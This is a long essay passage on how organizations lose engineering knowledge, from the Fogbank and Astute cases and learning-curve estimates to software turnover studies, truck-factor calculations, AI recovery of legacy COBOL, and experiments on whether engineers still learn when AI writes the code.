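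NNSA also lost time on another weapon, the B61 bomb, because of an outdated requirement. Tests showed that an old plastic part failed under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a replacement. The military had set those conditions in the 1960s and no longer needed the bomb to meet them. US Strategic Command took two years to tell NNSA this, and another two to change the requirement. NNSA then went back to the old plastic, which it could no longer make and had to salvage from dismantled bombs. Software engineers make a similar mistake when they maintain a special server for a bank that dropped the rule requiring it years ago.

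### The Astute submarine

In March 1997 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered three nuclear submarines of a new class, the Astute. Almost 20 years had passed since British engineers designed the previous class. The shipyard at Barrow had shrunk from more than 13,000 employees to about 3,000. Many designers had retired or changed careers, those who remained also had surface ships to design, and many suppliers of submarine parts had left the business. RAND, a research institute that studied the program for the ministry, notes that junior managers used to gain experience by working on one new submarine after another. Longer gaps between designs had ended that training.

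New three-dimensional design software raised costs, although the ministry and its contractor had expected it to save a lot of labor. Few British designers had used such tools, and the yard's version suited simple surface ships better than a densely packed submarine. The software also changed what the yard's workers had to know. They were used to relying on years of experience to build from drawings with little detail, and they had to learn to follow new drawings that specified the steps.

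By August 2002 the program was more than three years late. The ministry asked for help from Electric Boat, an American shipyard with recent experience of designing submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, around a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, began producing detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to fit out sections of the hull before joining the sections together. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director.

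By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. Only part of this was due to lost skills. RAND also blames high inflation and a contract that paid the yard for installing pipe and cable, so it installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip them out. The ministry had handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four, so it was slow to notice problems. Some useful knowledge in Britain also went unused. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refueled and repaired the navy's submarines, worked for another company and had no part in testing the Astute.

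The Barrow yard recovered. The Royal Navy commissioned the first Astute in August 2010, and by 2011 the yard had launched a second and was building three more. RAND faults the ministry for leaving the work of rebuilding skills out of its budget and schedule, but it does not conclude that governments should always avoid gaps between designs, since paying designers to stay in practice is also expensive. A software firm could reasonably accept a gap in training juniors if it has a realistic estimate of what starting again would cost.

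Electric Boat could help Barrow because it knew how to design submarines in general, and Barrow's own staff could supply the details of their yard. If every shipyard had stopped designing submarines at once, none could have given that help. Software firms would face the same problem if they all stopped training juniors.

### How fast factories forget

Fogbank and the Astute show that organizations can lose skills, but one-off cases cannot give a rate of loss. Economists estimate that rate from factories that build the same thing many times. Workers usually need fewer hours for each unit as the factory builds more of them. In the simplest version of this learning curve, the hours depend on how many units the factory has ever built, so it can never forget. To allow for forgetting, economists replace that total with a stock of experience that decays each month:

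hours per unit = A × E^(−b)

E this month = δ × E last month + units built last month

E is the stock of experience, and A is the number of hours a unit takes when E equals 1. b controls how quickly hours fall as experience grows. If b is about 0.32, every doubling of experience cuts the hours by 20%. δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, so if δ is 1, no experience is lost. If δ is below 1 and the factory builds at a steady rate, E levels off at monthly output divided by (1 − δ), where each month's new experience only replaces what is lost.

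In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard (2000) studied how Lockheed lost production experience while building the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built them quickly in the early 1970s and much more slowly later in the decade. The labor needed for each plane fell at first, then rose when output dropped, which a learning curve without forgetting cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, leaving about 61% after a year. He also found that only part of the experience carried over to a later version of the plane.

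An earlier and more famous estimate was much higher. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) estimated that the yards building Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War, lost about 25% of their experience every month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Peter Thompson, 2007) used fuller wartime records for the same ships and estimated a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month, close to Benkard's figure for Lockheed.

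The difference is very large over a year. The last column below assumes that each doubling of experience saves 20% of the labor, and that the factory then builds nothing for 12 months.

| Estimate | Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year's stop | Extra labor for the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 25% | 3% | About 200% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 4% to 6% | 48% to 61% | 17% to 27% |
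| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 17% |

If a yard building at a steady rate lost 25% of its experience each month, it would never have more than about four months' worth, however long it had been open. At 4%, the limit would be about 25 months' worth. The lower estimates are more believable because Thompson had better records and because he and Benkard got similar results from very different products. Even at those rates, a factory that stopped work would lose half its experience in about 11 to 17 months.

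The equation cannot identify what caused the apparent loss of experience. Workers may have left or gone out of practice, or the factory may have kept more people than it needed when orders fell, which raises the hours per unit even if nobody forgets anything. Argote, Beckman and Epple found no clear effect of staff turnover. But the Liberty yards had broken shipbuilding into simple, standard jobs that new workers could learn quickly, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of losing an engineer who understands a whole system.

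### Ford and its "gray beards"

Ford is a closer parallel to software firms than Lockheed or Barrow, because carmakers never stopped designing cars. Ford's own account of the knowledge it lost is less dramatic than Shaw's, in which the company had tried to replace people with AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company hired the 350 veterans over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. They train junior staff, run compulsory weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well.

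Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had not paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, he also said Ford had overestimated AI and not preserved what experienced engineers knew before many of them left. This limited the AI tools' ability to find problems early in development. In the statements Rogelberg quotes, Ford does not say it had replaced those engineers with AI.

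On this account, AI neither caused the loss nor made up for it. That is evidence against relying on AI to preserve what senior engineers know unless somebody records it first. It is weaker evidence about layoffs caused by AI.

Ford's quality has improved since it brought in the veterans. In one year, it rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new cars. Over the same period, it was also installing AI cameras to check parts on its assembly lines, more than 1,000 of them in 33 factories, so it is unclear how much the veterans contributed. The company still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. Ford's executives say these costs lag behind improvements in design, which is plausible, since a car designed badly in 2022 may not fail until 2026.

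### How far the comparison with software holds

Programmers have used Fogbank as a warning for at least ten years. In *Chasing Fogbank*, a column in Microsoft's developer magazine, Desmond (2016) applied the warning to software teams that disperse.

The comparison with factories is weak in one respect, because Lockheed needed skilled workers to build every plane, while a software firm can copy a finished program at almost no cost. If all the firm's engineers left, customers could keep using the product for some time. The learning curve therefore measures a cost that software firms hardly have. The closest equivalent would be the hours an engineer needs to make a change, but changes vary far more than airliners do.

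Software is also much easier to test than nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so NNSA had to judge a substitute for Fogbank by computer simulation. The Navy preferred the original because it had been used in real nuclear tests. A software team that suspects a hidden dependency can remove it from a copy of the program and see what breaks, often on the same day.

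That works only if the copy includes whatever depends on it. Shaw describes an engineer whose software measured wafers in a chip factory. When he changed some data that his component collected for its own use, customers complained because they had come to rely on it, though he had never meant to share it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if customers had adjusted their own systems to allow for it. Like the first makers of Fogbank, the engineer could not have documented the dependency because he did not know about it. At the online shop, a test copy would probably process payments without the old server, because the copy would not be connected to the real bank.

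Software firms may also have less time to recover. NNSA did not need to make Fogbank for about a decade, so losing the skill had no consequences until it wanted more. Naur's dead programs similarly keep running until someone asks for a change. NNSA then had years to find the impurity, while an engineer may have an hour to fix a failed payment system.

### When only the newcomers stop coming

In the Fogbank, Astute and L-1011 cases, the work stopped or slowed sharply. Software firms are doing more work than before and have mainly cut the number of newcomers. Under the forgetting equation, a factory that stops building loses experience every month, while a firm that raises its output gains experience faster. Anthropic's engineers write about eight times as much code as they used to, so by this measure they should know their systems better than ever.

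This is true only if people learn from the work that agents do. Suppose they learn from only a share of it, s, so that each month adds s × output to the stock of experience. With steady output, experience settles at s × output divided by (1 − δ). If a firm doubles its output but its engineers go from learning from all of it to learning from a quarter of it, their experience eventually falls to half its old level. Because the agents would still be finishing work quickly, the firm might not notice until one failed and someone had to take over.

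Cutting the intake of newcomers also does harm more slowly than closing a factory. The firm in the headcount model still had nearly all its seniors five years after it stopped hiring, and they would keep using and refreshing what they know. Benkard's rate of 4% a month would therefore greatly overstate the early loss. The harm comes later, when the seniors leave. Researchers have studied this slower loss much less, probably because a gradual fall in recruitment has no clear date or repair bill to examine, as a plant closure does. Even Ford is an imperfect example, because it lost veterans but the available reports do not show whether it had also cut its intake of juniors.

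Raymond and Dillon's contract reviews changed junior hiring at some firms earlier than at others, but the same firms also got Copilot earlier, so any later difference in how well they ran their systems could come from the tool rather than from lost knowledge. A better study would compare firms that use the same AI tools, some of which froze junior hiring for reasons unrelated to their systems, such as an order from a parent company. Researchers would need to follow them for about ten years, until many of their seniors had left, and record how long each firm took to fix failures that its records did not explain. If the firms that froze hiring were no slower, the critics would be wrong about juniors. If they were slower, and stayed slower for years after they resumed hiring juniors, the lost knowledge would have done lasting damage.

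## What departures do to software: defects, abandoned projects and legacy code

Without a ten-year comparison like that, the best evidence on lost knowledge in software comes from projects that lost engineers for ordinary reasons. Most teams keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which records every change, who made it and when. Researchers can therefore see which parts of a program a departing engineer worked on and what happened to those parts afterward.

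### Departures and defects

*Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a 2010 study by Audris Mockus of a large project at Avaya that made software for telephone switches. Customers were more likely to report defects after people had recently left the organization. There was no such increase after new people arrived, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organizational change, which included more than departures, together explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though the code's technical complexity mattered more.

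Other researchers got different results. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied much the same model to Google's Chrome browser. After controlling for how many people shared each part of the code, they unexpectedly found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, studied five projects, including the web framework Rails, and found that modules with more code from newcomers needed more bug fixes.

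| Study | Software | After people left | After people joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | Telephone switching at Avaya | More defects | No increase |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No significant link | More bug fixes |

Different circumstances may explain much of the disagreement. Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing and laying people off, while the Chrome team was growing fast, so a Chrome engineer who left probably had colleagues who knew the same code. Layoffs can also mean that a product is already in trouble, in which case some of Avaya's defects would have appeared anyway. Newcomers did no measurable harm in either of the company-run projects, which is useful to know for a firm deciding whether to hire juniors.

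The results can also depend on the software tool that researchers use to read the change records. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of how developers work together, using four tools for each. The conclusions of two studies held up, but the conclusion of the third could change with the choice of tool. Small differences between these studies therefore mean little.

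Interviews suggest that departures lead to defects partly because teams lose their knowledge of past failures. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research center, six of ten participants said that teams lose this knowledge because people keep joining and leaving. One said that this happened every six months. Another said the center's senior engineers did not have time to write down what they had learned.

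### Files whose authors have gone

Rigby, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, tried to measure the knowledge lost when developers leave, rather than the defects that follow. They assigned each line of code to the last person who changed it, and treated a file as abandoned when at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left. They counted how many files became abandoned in each three-month period.

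They borrowed two measures from banking to describe the bad quarters. Knowledge at risk is the loss that a project exceeds in only 5% of quarters. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those quarters. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard (2017) later repeated the work on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and seven other projects.

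| Files abandoned per quarter | Avaya | Chrome, first study | Chromium, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters measured | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| Median | 130 | 132 | 194 |
| Mean | 209 | 194 | 268 |
| Knowledge at risk | 642 | 444 | 682 |
| Expected shortfall | 797 | 709 | 700 |

At Avaya, the average loss in a bad quarter was almost four times the loss in an average quarter. Across the eight projects in the repeat study, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 11.4. A manager who plans for typical departures will be badly unprepared for a quarter in which several people leave together. The exact ratios are uncertain. Five percent of eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so the Avaya figure comes from a smooth curve fitted to very few points.

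Both teams also simulated the same number of departures with the leavers chosen at random. The simulated losses were usually larger than the real ones, probably because the people who have written most of a system are less likely to leave it.

Experienced colleagues usually took over the abandoned files. Wilson's (2021) review, also titled *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, reports that 81% of the people who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, and many had far more. The figure for Chrome was 54%, and newcomers in their first quarter adopted only 16% of the files. Rigby's team used records of who had worked on related code to predict the right successor, and was correct 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. Having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%. This supports the critics' worry about the supply of experienced people,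 although the data cover only those who took over the files, not others who could have.

In five of the eight projects Nassif and Robillard studied, more than half the abandoned files were still abandoned two years later. Some probably worked so well that nobody needed to touch them. Engineers may have been afraid to change others, and the records don't show which were which. The method also assumes that only the last person to edit a line understands it, which leaves out reviewers and anyone else who has read the code.

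### Calculating a truck factor

Managers often want a single number for how exposed a project is. The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a codebase with nobody who knows it. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, start by giving each person a degree-of-authorship score for each file:

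score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the person has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. ln is the natural logarithm, so other people's changes lower the score quickly at first and then more slowly.

A person counts as an author of a file if her score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score. Avelino's team chose these thresholds by manually checking 120 files.

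Suppose Ana created the online shop's payment file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it six times. Ana scores 5.41 and Ben scores 3.51. Ben passes the first test, but his score is 65% of Ana's, so she is the only author. If Ben had also made ten changes, his score would be 79% of hers and both would be authors.

The second stage uses the list of authors. It repeatedly removes the person who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The number of people removed is the truck factor. Suppose the shop has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 5, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Cara of files 8 to 10.

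| Person removed | Files that still have an author | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 10 | Remove Ana, who has the most files |
| Ana | 6 of 10 (files 5 to 10) | Remove Ben, who has four files to Cara's three |
| Ben | 3 of 10 (files 8 to 10) | Stop, because fewer than half have an author |

The shop's truck factor is two. This is common, since 65% of the 133 popular projects that Avelino's team measured had a truck factor of two or less. The team also asked developers from 67 of the projects about its results. In 84% of the usable answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors. Only 53% were positive or partly positive about the truck factor itself, so the method is better at identifying who wrote a system than at predicting how much trouble their departure would cause.

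### Projects that lost all their main developers

Three years later, some of the same researchers followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects to see what happens when a project loses everyone in its truck factor (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*). They counted a developer as gone if she had made no change for at least a year while the project continued. By that measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers at least once. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new main developer took over.

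One person was enough in 86% of the rescues, and most rescues came within a year. In 41% of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had made their first change only after the old ones left. This is evidence against the strictest reading of Naur, who thought that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. But some of these newcomers already knew the software. In a survey of the rescuers, 53% of those who explained their motives said they had been using the project.

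The rescuers rarely complained that the code was hard to understand. The obstacles they mentioned most often were lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy. Of the 27 who answered, four mentioned the need to stay compatible with what existing users relied on, and three mentioned their own lack of experience. But the survey went only to people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

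The surviving projects were also small, with a median of 54 files when they lost their developers. One person can read that many in a few weeks and rewrite the ones she doesn't understand. A company's payment system may have thousands of files, and it has to keep working while someone learns and rewrites it. But a company can pay someone to take over, while the open-source projects mostly depended on volunteers. The 59% of projects that found no new main developer may have failed because nobody wanted the job, so the survival rate is a poor estimate of how often systems fail because knowledge was lost.

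### Authors who never read the code

Each of these calculations assumes that people understand the code they have written. This was never quite true, since people forget their own code and paste in other people's, but someone usually had to think about a piece of code to write it. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that coding agents have broken the link between writing code and understanding it. An agent can write a whole module, and the record may carry the name of the engineer who approved it, whether they reviewed it carefully, glanced at it or did not read it.

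Software firms now commonly use AI to write code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Once an agent's session ends, engineers can't ask it about a change, as they could ask a colleague.

Suppose Ben and Cara at the online shop had agents write all their changes and approved them unread. The records would look the same, so the calculated truck factor would still be two. But only Ana would understand any of the code, and she knows just half the files. If she left, nobody would understand any of it, so the real truck factor would be one. If Ana had worked the same way, it would be zero, because nobody would understand the code even before anyone left.

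One possible repair is to give people less credit for code that AI wrote. Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. They looked at source files that contained links to ChatGPT conversations and found that developers had copied an average of 39% of the code. They then took 24 well-known projects and removed 39% of the lines each developer had added to some of the files, varying the share of files from 10% to 50%. Their expertise formula, unlike the 2016 one, counts lines added. Of the 120 truck factors they recalculated, 87 changed and 86 of those fell, typically by two people. For the code editor Visual Studio Code, the truck factor fell from 18 to 16 when half the files were affected.

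In the simulation, the truck factor changes depending on who gets the credit, but it does not measure how much anyone understood. Wheeler thinks no change in how credit is assigned can fix this, because one developer may have studied an agent's module closely without ever changing it, while another has approved dozens of changes to it without understanding any of them. He offers no new data, and he probably goes too far in treating the record of changes as worthless, since someone who has repaired a file by hand ten times surely knows something about it. But such evidence becomes scarcer as agents take over the repairs as well.

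Wheeler wants firms to measure whether engineers can predict how a system will respond to an input they have not seen, find the right place for a change, and explain a design decision whose reason is not obvious. Naur used similar abilities to recognize someone who had a program's theory. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests a simple test for student teams that would also suit firms. Some time after the students finish work with AI, the teacher asks them to change it to see whether they still understand it.

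The shop could use the same removal procedure with test results. It would test Ana, Ben and Cara on each of the ten files, list who passed, and then remove them one by one. A large firm could test a sample of files, starting with those that would do the most damage if they failed. Testing takes time, and people can learn to pass a test without understanding the system, as Wheeler admits. He also says that nobody has yet built a way to measure understanding continuously across a whole team and system. Even so, a manager would learn more from a rough test of 20 important files than from an exact truck factor calculated from approvals given without reading the code.

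### What AI recovers from old code

Firms that run legacy systems, meaning old systems still in use, already have to work without most of the original developers. Many of these systems are in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from 1959, and banks, insurers and governments still run billions of lines of it. According to *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025), people have often changed these systems extensively without any help from the original developers. AI can read such code quickly, and several research teams are trying to use it to recover what the developers knew.

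The first obstacle was that a COBOL program could be too long for a language model to read at once. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* describes a system in which two AI agents together explain the functions, then the files and then the whole project, passing along information about how the parts fit together.

COBOL also separates the steps of a calculation from the descriptions of its data. Suppose one line copies a payment amount into another field, but a description elsewhere in the program gives that field room for only five digits. A payment of 123,456 then becomes 23,456. An AI that summarizes only the steps would miss this. *CoSTAR* (2026) reports that earlier work on documenting legacy code had not studied how to include these data descriptions in summaries of COBOL sections, the natural units of a program's business logic. Its system identifies and explains the data names a section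 uses before writing the summary.

*AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that also reads the files around the program, such as job schedules and settings. It lists the business rules written explicitly in the code and those it can infer from default values, error handling and links between modules. It gives each rule's location in the code and rates its confidence in the rule as high, medium or low. A system like this would probably find that the online shop sends one bank's payments through the old server. It might infer that the bank needs this, but it could not find the reason unless the bank's agreement were in the files.

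AI is therefore much better at recovering what a system does than why it does it. Shaw reported the same weakness in tools that reconstruct a system's design. AI also misses dependencies that exist only in other people's systems, like the one that surprised the chip-factory engineer.

### How researchers check the results

Researchers usually test AI summaries of code by comparing them with summaries that people wrote. Old COBOL often has none, which is why firms want the AI's help. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model can produce a fluent summary, and assign it a high probability, while completely misreading the business logic. It proposes combining several automatic checks to decide which summaries a firm can use and which an expert should review. That reduces the experts' work, but the firm still needs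 an expert who can recognize a wrong summary.

In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), experienced COBOL developers ranked the work of a specialized model and two general models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The specialized model came first in every task that translated Java, a more modern language, into COBOL. But most firms that modernize want to translate code out of COBOL, and the general models were already old by 2026. The rankings were also relative, so even the best translations may have been wrong.

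It is also hard to test AI tools on realistic legacy code. In *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), researchers had AI agents write COBOL programs and then degrade them to look like legacy code. Two specialists with decades of experience recognized some typical old patterns but thought the programs were too clean. They noticed that the programs never used COPY, a command that pulls in shared definitions from other files and is used throughout real systems. The programs also rarely used a feature that lets a program read the same stretch of memory in two different ways. Both features make old code hard to follow, so an AI that explains these programs well could still do badly on a real bank's system.

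A translation of an old program is easier to check than an explanation of it, because a firm can run both versions on the same inputs for months and look for differences. This works even if nobody understands either program, although it can miss cases that come up once in ten years. A translation also preserves everything, including rules that no longer serve any purpose.

### Testing whether AI can replace a departed team

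None of these checks shows whether a firm could still run a system safely with AI after losing the people who know it. A direct test would use a system whose old team has moved on but is still willing to help. Before the test, the old team would write down the reasons behind the system's odd features and the outside dependencies they know about. They would also pick past failures and change requests, and remove all trace of the solutions from the records.

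Engineers who had never worked on the system would then handle these cases with AI and whatever records remained. A second group would do the same without AI, and the old team would handle similar cases that were new to it. The researchers would record how long each group took, whether its fixes worked and whether they broke anything customers relied on. They would also need to report separate results for cases whose cause lay outside the code and records, because the AI should be weakest on those.

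Wrong answers matter as much as missing ones. Suppose the old team listed 40 reasons and the AI got 30 right. If it marked the other ten as unknown, the engineers would know where to be careful. If it invented plausible reasons instead, one explanation in four would be false, and a newcomer would have trouble telling which.

If the newcomers with AI matched the old team on both kinds of case, that would strongly support the view that a few senior engineers and AI can carry a firm's knowledge. If they matched it only where the records held the answer, a firm could rely on AI only for systems where somebody had written down the reasons behind the design. Matching the old team on routine changes alone would prove little, since abandoned programs often keep running for years.

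A firm can run a small version of this test whenever a senior engineer gives notice. In her last weeks, she and an AI agent would separately answer the same 50 questions about why her systems are the way they are. Where their answers differ, she can say which is right, and the firm can record her reasons.

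## Do engineers still learn when AI does the work?

A departing engineer's notes on why a system was built the way it was will help only if someone learns the system well enough to use them, and that person will probably be working with AI. Learning can mean picking up a new programming tool in an hour, getting to know one firm's systems over a year, or becoming a senior engineer over several years. People who argue about AI and learning often treat these as the same thing, but controlled experiments have so far mainly tested the first kind.

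### Learning a new tool in an hour

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe the experiment that Allan cited as evidence that AI holds back junior engineers. They recruited 52 programmers online and paid each $150. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that have to do several things at once.

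Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled any that were missing. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and would write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but were told to finish the programs as fast as possible.

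The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The usual summary, "17% lower", refers to percentage points; the AI group's average score was about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

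Of the trial's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though Allan described them as junior engineers and Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Some of that experience may have come before their first job. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, though some of these groups were tiny. The trial is better evidence about anyone learning something unfamiliar, including a senior engineer who has just changed firms, than about juniors in particular.

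The gap was largest on questions that asked people to find and explain errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical person without AI ran into three errors, and the typical person with it ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin did not include the breakdown by question type in the plan they registered before the trial, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, AI does the most harm to people's ability to find and explain errors, which engineers need when AI gets something wrong.

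In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers assumed. The paper doesn't show that people using AI were slower, and a quiz on one library cannot measure general ability.

### How people used the AI

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had worked.

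| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
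| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. This suggests that an engineer can use AI on a new subject without learning less. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who already understood this kind of programming may have asked better questions. The best score, 86%, comes from only two people. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so extra time spent typing doesn't explain the higher ones.

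Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because agents leave people with less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of tool in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web game. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

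Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. The gap in scores on those questions was more than 0.8 standard deviations (the typical difference between one person and the average), compared with 0.74 in the Trio trial. All the students then added features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written more of the code themselves did better.

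Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted edits automatically scored 62%. But the first group also knew more web programming beforehand. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, about the same as those who pasted in the instructions. This result doesn't fit the pattern in the Trio trial, so advice to ask AI for explanations is sensible, but little evidence supports it.

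### What people still know after the AI has gone

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three exercises in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the web search group 69%. On questions about the work immediately afterward, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little in between, so the ChatGPT users' lower scores came from learning less to begin with. Bergh and Vassar also describe an earlier experiment in which beginners learning Python with AI remembered as much as those without it, both immediately and a week later, so the effect does not always appear.

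Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews similar experiments in other subjects. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school mathematics students a GPT-4 tutor. These students did 48% better on practice problems than students without a tutor, but 17% worse on a later exam they took on their own. A version of the tutor that gave hints improved practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In Barcaui's experiment with 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had not.

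Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 students. Those who had used an assistant did better on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations. Fan thinks results depend on how much of the thinking the learner does, which fits nearly all these studies. But researchers have randomly assigned only what the tool offers, not how people use it, so stronger students may simply use it better.

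Studies of people at work are also divided. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background who used AI to do data science. The consultants could no longer do the work without the AI, and Wiles's team compared the tool to an exoskeleton. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of call-center workers whose AI suggested what to tell customers. These workers stayed faster even when the AI was down. Call-center workers have much the same conversations repeatedly, so they could memorize good answers. A software engineer debugging an unfamiliar failure is probably more like the consultants.

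### How large the loss is

A loss of understanding may be worth accepting if AI saves enough time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured both understanding and time in a study of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote Java code for one short task by hand and for another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in the code each person had produced and in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the person had never seen.

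| Code | Time to write | Planted errors found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | None | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using AI therefore saved people ten minutes, but they then took half a minute longer to look for errors and missed more of them. Compared with code they had never seen, they found about 22 percentage points more of the errors in code they had written by hand, and about 13 points more in code they had written with AI. Both gains come to roughly 0.9 points per minute of work. The comparison is inexact because the unseen code contained five errors and the other pieces four. But it suggests that AI users may have learned less because they spent less time on the code, and that they could learn as much in a day if they used the saved time to work on more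 code.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Screen recordings showed that people did not test the AI's code more thoroughly than their own, though they had time to spare. One said he stopped once the tests passed and left the rest as "a problem for my future self". The programs were single functions that a person could read in two minutes, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program.

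### Learning a firm's systems over a year

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a newcomer learns a firm's systems. The best evidence on that is what engineers say about their own work. Feng and colleagues studied ten junior and ten senior engineers, and gave the juniors 30 minutes to fix the frozen web application with an AI agent. Five of the juniors fixed all three faults. Another, who knew little of the programming language, held back from using the agent to make changes, asked questions about concepts instead, and fixed none. In the Trio trial, people who worked that way did well, but they had a tutorial and simpler tasks. A junior with a deadline may not have time to work in the way that teaches the most.

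Afterward, half the juniors rated their understanding of the application at two out of five. Their average confidence that they could code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of five. Both figures are self-ratings, and the drop in confidence may mean the juniors were judging themselves more accurately than before.

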